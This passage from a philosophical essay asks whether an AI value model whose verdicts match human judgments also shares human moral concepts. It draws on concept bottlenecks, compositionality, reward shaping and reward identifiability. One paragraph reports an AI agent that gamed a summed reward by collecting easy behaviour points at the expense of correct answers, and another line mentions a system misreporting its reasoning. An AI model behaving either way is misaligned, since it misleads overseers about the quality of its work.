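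A user can correct such a model for a single case. If a radiologist sees that the model has missed a bone spur, she can change that value and the grade will update. Her change is only another input, so the model stays the same for the next patient. But the design also allows lasting corrections. If the total-minus-gap model had to read written applications, its first stage would estimate the total and the gap, and its second stage would subtract the gap from the total. An engineer could double the weight on the total in the second stage. She could also retrain the first stage if it failed to count, say, the welfare people get from unpaid care, and this would change every verdict that depends on the total.

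The bottleneck works as intended only if each value represents only what its label describes. Researchers have found that these models sometimes encode extra information in the values, a problem known as leakage. For instance, a model might output a gap of 8.01 instead of 8, with the extra 0.01 indicating that the applicant lives in a city. The second stage could learn to rely on this, and an engineer who then changed the weight on the gap would unknowingly change how the model treats applicants who live in cities.

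The list of concepts also limits which corrections the model can take. A model whose bottleneck contained only the smaller amount would be the worst-off model again, and it could not use a correction about the total. Longer lists help, but they take more work to label and make leakage harder to notice. Some researchers now have language models propose the concepts, and others have added layers of named concepts to language models. Some reward models also score an answer separately for qualities such as honesty and length, then combine the scores. Such designs are much better established for classifying images than for moral judgment, where people would disagree about what belongs on the list.

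### If the models would agree after every correction

A deflationist can reply by also assuming agreement under change, meaning that the two models would still agree after any correction. We can then treat the corrections as a further input. A larger table would list a verdict for each choice after each series of corrections, and it would be the same for both models. The dilemma returns, because no correction would reveal a difference between them.

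This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it abandons the claim that agreement in verdicts is enough. It also sets a demanding requirement. To stay in agreement, the worst-off model would have to respond to "give total welfare twice the weight" by changing its score to the total plus twice the smaller amount. No engineer would guess this from the worst-off formula without knowing what the total is and how it combines with the gap to produce the old verdicts, so some person or component would have to supply that knowledge. The model would also have to stay in agreement after every other correction that people could put into words. A system that passed would respond to talk about totals and gaps just as a system built on them would, and it would be strange to insist that it lacked those concepts. The example models would then illustrate a difference in how they are built more than a difference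 in concepts.

The two systems could still differ in other ways. One might misreport how it reached a verdict, and someone who gives credit for motives might give one system more credit than the other. Edits that refer to parts by position could also affect the systems differently, but nobody states a moral reason by referring to a part's position.

In practice, people can't check a model's verdict on every choice or its response to every series of corrections. Its internal concepts are evidence about which corrections will work. Yang and Park's results suggest that this evidence is hard to interpret, but a developer who looked only at performance on the cases she had taught would have learned even less, since most of their networks did well on those cases whether or not the lesson had generalized to others.

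Instead of correcting a model when people change their minds, the deflationist could discard it and train a new one on the new verdicts, much as Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to copy an existing model's outputs. The old model's concepts would then be irrelevant, but someone would still need the concept of total welfare to work out the new verdicts. Lee and colleagues already had a model that gave the outputs they wanted, whereas the charity has only a reason and perhaps a few examples. Before it can train a replacement, someone has to work out what that reason implies for (20, 1) and for every other choice that nobody has mentioned.

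## Combining a value concept with other concepts

People rarely use a value concept alone. They may ask for an option that is fair and cheap, or for a list of donors who think a decision was fair. The last of the four claims against the deflationary view is that a concept that matches a human value concept on its own may not match it in combinations like these.

People can understand such combinations without learning each one separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the traditional explanation is that the meaning of a complex expression depends on its structure and the meanings of its parts. Someone who knows "book", "thieves" and "steal" can understand "book thieves steal" on first hearing it. On this principle, replacing a part with a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. If two parts apply to the same things in every possible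 case but differ in meaning, we can safely swap them in some sentences but not in others.

### Words that allow a swap and words that don't

Suppose the people at the charity call an option "fair" if no available alternative gives the worse-off person more. A system has learned to call an option "fair" if no available alternative scores higher on the total minus the gap between the two people's amounts. When the options are distributions between two people, the two concepts apply to the same options in every possible world. These instructions use "fair" in seven different combinations.

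| Word | Instruction | Is the swap safe? |
|---|---|---|
| not | Reject any option that is not fair. | Yes |
| and | Find an option that is fair and costs less than £1,000. | Yes |
| necessarily | Adopt a rule only if it necessarily picks a fair option. | Yes |
| believes that | Thank every donor who believes that the decision was fair. | No |
| because | Praise any manager who chose an option because it was fair. | No |
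| intends to | Hire trainees who intend to choose fair options. | No |
| blames her for | If Bob blames the manager for choosing an unfair option, apologise to him for it. | No |

The instructions with "not" and "and" depend only on which options are fair. The instruction with "necessarily" also depends on which options would be fair in other possible worlds, so it can separate concepts that match only by accident. For instance, "Caesar conquered Gaul" and "Cicero is identical to Cicero" are both true, but only the second is necessarily true. In Carnap's artificial language for reasoning about necessity, expressions with the same intension can replace each other even after "necessarily". The two concepts of fairness share an intension, so the system can follow the first three instructions correctly.

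A system that substitutes its own concept for "fair" can get the instruction about belief wrong. Suppose a donor sees that the worse-off person gets 6 in (9, 6) and 5 in (5, 5), and concludes that choosing (9, 6) was fair. She has never thought about totals or gaps. The system will look for a belief about totals and gaps, which she doesn't have, so it won't send her a letter.

The other three fail for similar reasons. A manager may choose (9, 6) because the worse-off person gets more, and a trainee may intend to choose in the same way, without either of them calculating the gap. If another manager picks (5, 5), Bob may blame her for leaving the worse-off person with less. He doesn't blame her for a low value of total minus gap, and he would be baffled if she apologized for that.

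"Ought" is a less serious case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: perhaps you ought to call your sister, but it sounds false that you ought to call your sister and be identical to yourself. Anyone who does one of these things does the other, so a deflationist needn't worry about the difference. "Believes", "because", "intends" and "blames" are harder to dismiss because the system is instructed to find out how people think.

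Some philosophers try to explain belief without hyperintensional distinctions. Robert Stalnaker suggests that someone fails to see that two sentences are necessarily equivalent because she doesn't know what one of them expresses. Critics usually object that a mathematician can understand the sentence "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" and still wonder whether it is true. Even if Stalnaker is right, the charity's list of donors has to depend on what each donor would recognise as her own opinion.

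A deflationist can reply that a list of donors is an output, so two systems that produce different lists lack full-input agreement. The deflationist can also point out that a system can report other people's use of a concept without choosing by it. A utilitarian, for example, can accurately describe what a Kantian believes. So, as with explanations, the total-minus-gap model could keep making the charity's choices, as long as another part of the system supplied the human concept of fairness whenever an instruction was about someone's thoughts.

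### Adding points for a kept promise

Value models also combine by arithmetic. Suppose the charity decides that keeping promises should count, and adds 3 points to the score of any option that keeps one. Ann and Bob can each have 4 units in a way that keeps a promise, or 6 in a way that breaks it.

| Option | Worst-off score | Total-minus-gap score | Half the total-minus-gap score |
|---|---|---|---|
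| (4, 4), promise kept | 4 + 3 = 7 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| (6, 6), promise broken | 6 | 12 | 6 |

The worst-off model now scores keeping the promise higher, while the total-minus-gap model scores breaking it higher, although the two models agree on every choice without promises. The total-minus-gap model gives twice as many points for the same improvement in welfare, so 3 points for a promise count for half as much. If we halve that model's scores before adding the points for the promise, the two models agree again.

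The deflationist can fairly say that this example is about units, not concepts. Raising the setting by 3 degrees also has different effects on a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermostat. The models originally agreed only on the order of the options, which isn't enough information for adding scores together. Once they give the same scores, adding 3 points to both can't make them disagree.

Halving doesn't work for every pair of models that share a ranking. For example, the egalitarian score that matches the prioritarian formula √x + √y is a quarter of that formula's square. Suppose a kept promise adds 2 points to the prioritarian score. Starting from (1, 1), the prioritarian score rises from 2 to 4, so the egalitarian score must rise by 3, from 1 to 4. Starting from (4, 4), the prioritarian score rises from 4 to 6, so the egalitarian score must rise by 5, from 4 to 9. No fixed number of egalitarian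 points for a promise therefore gives the same verdicts in every case. The charity would have to convert each egalitarian score by doubling its square root before adding the promise's 2 points.

Even "and" can become unsafe when a system applies it to scores. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that learn separate tasks, such as collecting red objects and collecting keys, and can then combine them without further training. To collect red keys, an agent gives each goal the lower of its two scores. To collect anything that is red or a key, it uses the higher score.

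Suppose the charity uses this method to look for an option that is fair and cheap, with a cheapness score of 9 for (4, 4) and 5 for (6, 6). With the worst-off model, the combined scores are 4 for (4, 4) and 5 for (6, 6), so the charity picks (6, 6). With the total-minus-gap model, they are 8 and 5, so it picks (4, 4). Swapping the models was safe when "and" meant that an option had to be on two lists, but it isn't safe here unless the scores use the same units.

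Developers often have to add scores for different qualities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an AI agent whose reward was the sum of points for a correct answer and points for four kinds of good behaviour, including basing the answer on evidence. The agent could earn the behaviour points even when its answer was wrong. Those points were often easier to get, and the agent learned to collect them even when this made its answers less correct. Doubling the points for correctness wouldn't change which answers counted as more correct, but it would change how many behaviour points could make up for a given loss of correctness.

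### Adding a third person

The proof that the two example models agree covers only cases with two people. With three, "the gap" needs a definition. If it is the difference between the best-off person and the worst-off, the models rank (5, 5, 5) and (9, 9, 4) differently. The worst-off model ranks (5, 5, 5) higher, with a score of 5 against 4. The total-minus-gap model ranks (9, 9, 4) higher, with a score of 22 − 5 = 17 against 15 − 0 = 15.

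To see why, call the three amounts x, y and z, from highest to lowest. The new score is

(x + y + z) − (x − z) = y + 2z.

The best-off person's amount still cancels out, but the middle person's amount now counts. Two-person choices could not have revealed this because they have no middle person.

The gap could also be defined in other ways for three people. We could add up how far everyone else is ahead of the worst-off person. In (9, 9, 4) that is 5 + 5 = 10, so the score is 12, and (5, 5, 5) again ranks higher. Subtracting this sum from the total always leaves three times the smallest amount, so the models give the same verdicts about all distributions between three people. A third version adds up the gaps between every pair of people. This also gives (9, 9, 4) a score of 12, but it ranks (9, 5, 5) below (5, 5, 5), by 11 to 15, although nobody is worse off in (9, 5, 5). All three versions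 of the gap are identical when there are only two people.

The worst-off model has the same problem, though it is easier to miss. When there are only two people, the worse-off person is also everyone except the better-off one. If the charity extends the idea that way, it should add up what everyone except the best-off person gets, and (9, 9, 4) beats (5, 5, 5) by 13 to 10. So knowing which concept a model uses makes some extensions more natural than others, but it doesn't determine what the model should do with three people.

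A deflationist can correctly reply that the agreement covered too narrow a domain. If "every possible choice" includes choices for three people, the first two models never agreed on every choice, and the example is no different from any other wrong verdict. But the same problem returns if the domain widens again, to include choices between helping two people and helping three. The version of the total-minus-gap model that matches the worst-off model for three people gives (5, 5) a score of 10 and (4, 4, 4) a score of 12, while the worst-off model ranks (5, 5) higher. The models disagree until someone divides the score by the number of people. A deflationist can include all such cases in the definition of agreement, but a developer has to think of them before she can check them.

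Two models that gave the same scores for groups of every size would still agree when people added their scores to other scores, took the lower of two scores or averaged over uncertain outcomes, because those combinations use only an option's score. The deflationist's replies about scale and domain therefore deal with this arithmetic, as well as with "not", "and" and "necessarily". They don't help with "believes", "because", "intends" and "blames", where replacing one concept with another can change whether a sentence is true, even if both concepts give every option in every possible world the same score. For those words, the deflationist needs full-input agreement.

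### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

Researchers have studied a similar question about reward functions in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. When the agent takes an action a in a state s and reaches a new state s′, it receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

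In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to change the rewards without changing which policies are optimal, called potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for states that end the task. The new reward is

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.5 and a van can deliver medicine over a bridge for 10 points or through a tunnel for 9. Either route takes two steps. The bridge has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. Driving onto the bridge now earns an extra 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. Driving off it one step later loses 5 points, which are discounted to 2.5. The two changes cancel, so at the start the bridge route is still worth 5 points and the tunnel route 4.5. In general, potential-based shaping changes the value of every route from the same starting point by the same amount.

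Unlike doubling a score, shaping is safe to combine with other rewards. If the developer adds points for a kept promise, the shaped and unshaped versions still have the same optimal policies, because the shaping cancels. But whether the shaping cancels depends on the discount rate. If the van later uses a γ of 0.9 with the old shaping points, the bridge is worth 9 + 2.5 − 4.5 = 7 and the tunnel 8.1, so the van takes the tunnel. Without shaping, the bridge would be worth 9 and the tunnel 8.1, so the van would take the bridge.

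Shaping can also go wrong if the points no longer depend on where the agent ends up. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) explains that a shaped reward defined over states and actions carries information about the environment where the agent learned it. If turning left leads onto the bridge, a system might attach the bridge's 2.5 points to turning left. If the roads then change, it will still give those points for turning left, even though the turn now leads somewhere else.

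Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about a reward function. Someone who sees all the optimal policies learns only which actions are best in each state, and many reward functions fit that. The researchers consider this a problem only if reward functions that produce the same data could produce different results in the use people plan to make of them. This makes the deflationary view more precise by adding the condition that the verdicts must determine the result of the planned use. The ranking of two-person distributions is enough to pick the best one from a list, but not to decide whether 3 points for a promise should change the choice.

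One of their results is that we can learn more from people's mistakes than from perfect judgments. If someone always ranks (6, 6) above (5, 5), we learn only that she scores (6, 6) higher. Now suppose she sometimes makes mistakes, and her chance of preferring the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the scores. The worst-off scores differ by 1, so someone who used them would prefer (6, 6) about 73% of the time. The total-minus-gap scores differ by 2, so someone who used those would prefer it about 88% of the time. An observer who knew that mistakes followed this formula could tell which scale she used from how often she preferred (6, 6).

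Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are good enough for finding an optimal policy in a single, unchanging environment. The same data may not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose the medicine can go by van or by boat, and the seas are equally likely to be calm or rough. One reward function gives the boat 6 points in either case. Another gives it 12 in calm seas and 0 in rough ones, which also averages 6. If going by road earns 5 under both functions, the boat is optimal under both. But if the chance of rough seas rises to 90%, the boat averages only 1.2 under the second function, and the road becomes optimal under that function. Choices made in the old conditions could not show that the first function rewards delivering the medicine while the second rewards a calm crossing.

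The researchers prove a much stronger version of this. For any reward function and any new environment, they can construct a second reward function that has the same expected rewards as the first in the old environment, but any expected rewards they choose wherever the new environment works differently. The proof requires rewards that depend on where the agent ends up, as the boat's do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that no standard model for inferring rewards from behaviour can guarantee the right optimal policies if the environment or the discount rate changes.

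*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that observing two experts with the same reward function in different environments can reveal everything about that function except an added constant, if the environments differ in the right way. The inferred reward then transfers exactly to a wide range of new environments. But if the experts are only approximately optimal, the inferred reward can still do very badly in a new environment.

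A deflationist can accept all these results, because they concern reward functions that agree in one environment but not in every case. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that inferring someone's real preferences is crucial if the aim is to understand what she wants, but not fundamentally important if the aim is only to imitate her. People who plan to give an agent her preferences and use it in a new environment are closer to the aim of understanding her, even if they care only about what the agent does.

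### Agreeing on "right" but not on "good"

Two moral theories can also agree on which acts are right but disagree about what is good. In *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, Suikkanen points out that this may be true of a theory and its consequentialist counterpart.

Suppose Ann can't remember whether she told the lie that would have stopped her two colleagues from lying. Lying would have been wrong under both the absolute ban on lying and its consequentialist counterpart. But someone who accepts the ban may also think that one lie is better than two, so the outcome would be better if Ann had lied. Under the counterpart, any outcome in which Ann lies is worse from her point of view than any in which she doesn't. So the theories differ on what Ann should hope she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that verdicts about what is good or better directly guide only what we should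 desire or prefer, while verdicts about what is right also guide what we should do.

Suikkanen reports and accepts Dreier's reply that this difference isn't important. The two theories agree about the properties that guide action. If a theory's claims about what is good have no connection with which acts are right, or with what makes them right, "good" is only a label the theory attaches to certain things.

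The label can start to guide action when people combine it with other words. Suppose a system has to follow the instruction "If things turned out for the best, send Ann flowers", and learns that Ann told the lie. Ann should get flowers on the first theory but not on its counterpart. Dreier could answer that sending flowers is an act, so two theories that agree on every act must agree about the flowers. The counterpart would need some other expression for outcomes that call for flowers. This is a good answer for someone who applies the whole theory to a choice, but it is less useful to the person who wrote the instruction, because she used the word "best" and the system would have to know that its own concept of the best outcome wasn't the one she meant.

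### Whether shared concepts come before shared values

Rane and colleagues support their claim that shared concepts must come before shared values with an example about juice. Young children tend to think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume, the two may find it hard to agree on a fair way to share the juice.

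The example shows that agreement can depend on the domain, but not that concepts matter when verdicts agree, because the child's mistake leads to a wrong verdict. If every glass in the house had the same shape, a higher level would always mean more juice, and the adult and the child would agree about every glass. They would start to disagree when a guest brought a wider one.

Rane and colleagues also discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the system's failure to understand the concept of crossing without a crosswalk. People get this concept by combining others they already have, so anyone who understands "pedestrian", "crossing the road" and "not at a crosswalk" can recognise such a person without having seen one before. A system that had learned "pedestrian at a crosswalk" as a single unit might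 do well on ordinary streets but lack the separate concepts it would need to form the new one.

The claim that shared concepts must come first is too strong if taken literally. In every choice involving two people, the total-minus-gap model gives the same verdict as people who care only about the worse-off person, even though it doesn't share their concept. The claim is much more plausible when people give a system instructions in ordinary language, because they can use "fair" in sentences that nobody has tested.

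Rane and colleagues also state their goal in two ways that don't quite match. They want people to be able to communicate with AI systems in a way that is "functionally equivalent" to communicating with other people. A deflationist could adopt that goal unchanged, because it concerns only a conversation's inputs and outputs. But they also argue that our standard for mutual understanding should be a shared conceptual structure rather than the use of language itself. A system that passed every conversational test but had an unfamiliar internal structure would meet the first standard but not the second.

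People and AI systems need to share ways of combining concepts as well as the concepts themselves. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó imagined Crypto-English, a language with the same words, word meanings and grammar as English, except that two sentences have exchanged meanings. In Crypto-English, "Elephants are grey" means that Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" means that elephants are grey. An English speaker and a Crypto-English speaker would agree about the meaning of every word in these sentences and still misunderstand each other.

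### Concepts people can't express

In some cases people might have no concept to share. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could have alien contents, which human language can't currently express. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, but it might also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so thoroughly that people couldn't work out what kind of thing to look for.

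This system at least sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't, which a system that draws maps might not do. If that system could redesign its own methods, it might end up with maps that mix space, time and politics in ways no sentence could capture. Even a system that writes fluent English could use our words to express meanings of its own.

Translation can't help here, because it requires both languages to have the same content. Cappelen and Dever still think we could communicate with such systems, or do something close to it. We could bridge to an alien content by finding a content of ours that plays a similar role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without describing it, but a listener who treats it as a report that the speaker is in pain will usually respond well. Or we could integrate the alien content into our language by introducing a new word and stipulating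 that it applies to whatever the system's category applies to.

Both methods have limits when people combine their results with other concepts. "If I am in pain, call a doctor" is a sensible instruction, but "If ouch, call a doctor" isn't, so a bridge that works for a whole utterance may not work for its parts. A stipulated word works better in some combinations than in others.

Suppose the charity's value model always gives the right verdict, and the staff discover that it relies on a feature nobody has a name for. They call the feature "zib". They can now tell the model to find a zib option that costs less than £1,000, or to reject every option that isn't zib, because the model can check which options have the feature. They can also truthfully tell Bob that the model picked (9, 6) because that option is zib. But this won't help him understand the choice, and until someone teaches him to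 recognise zib options, he can't intend to choose them or blame a manager for ignoring them.

Cappelen and Dever present much of this as exploratory, and they argue only that alien contents are possible. A value model whose verdicts always matched people's couldn't be entirely alien, because people would already have a concept that applied to the same options as its approval. At most, they would be unable to grasp the features behind that approval.
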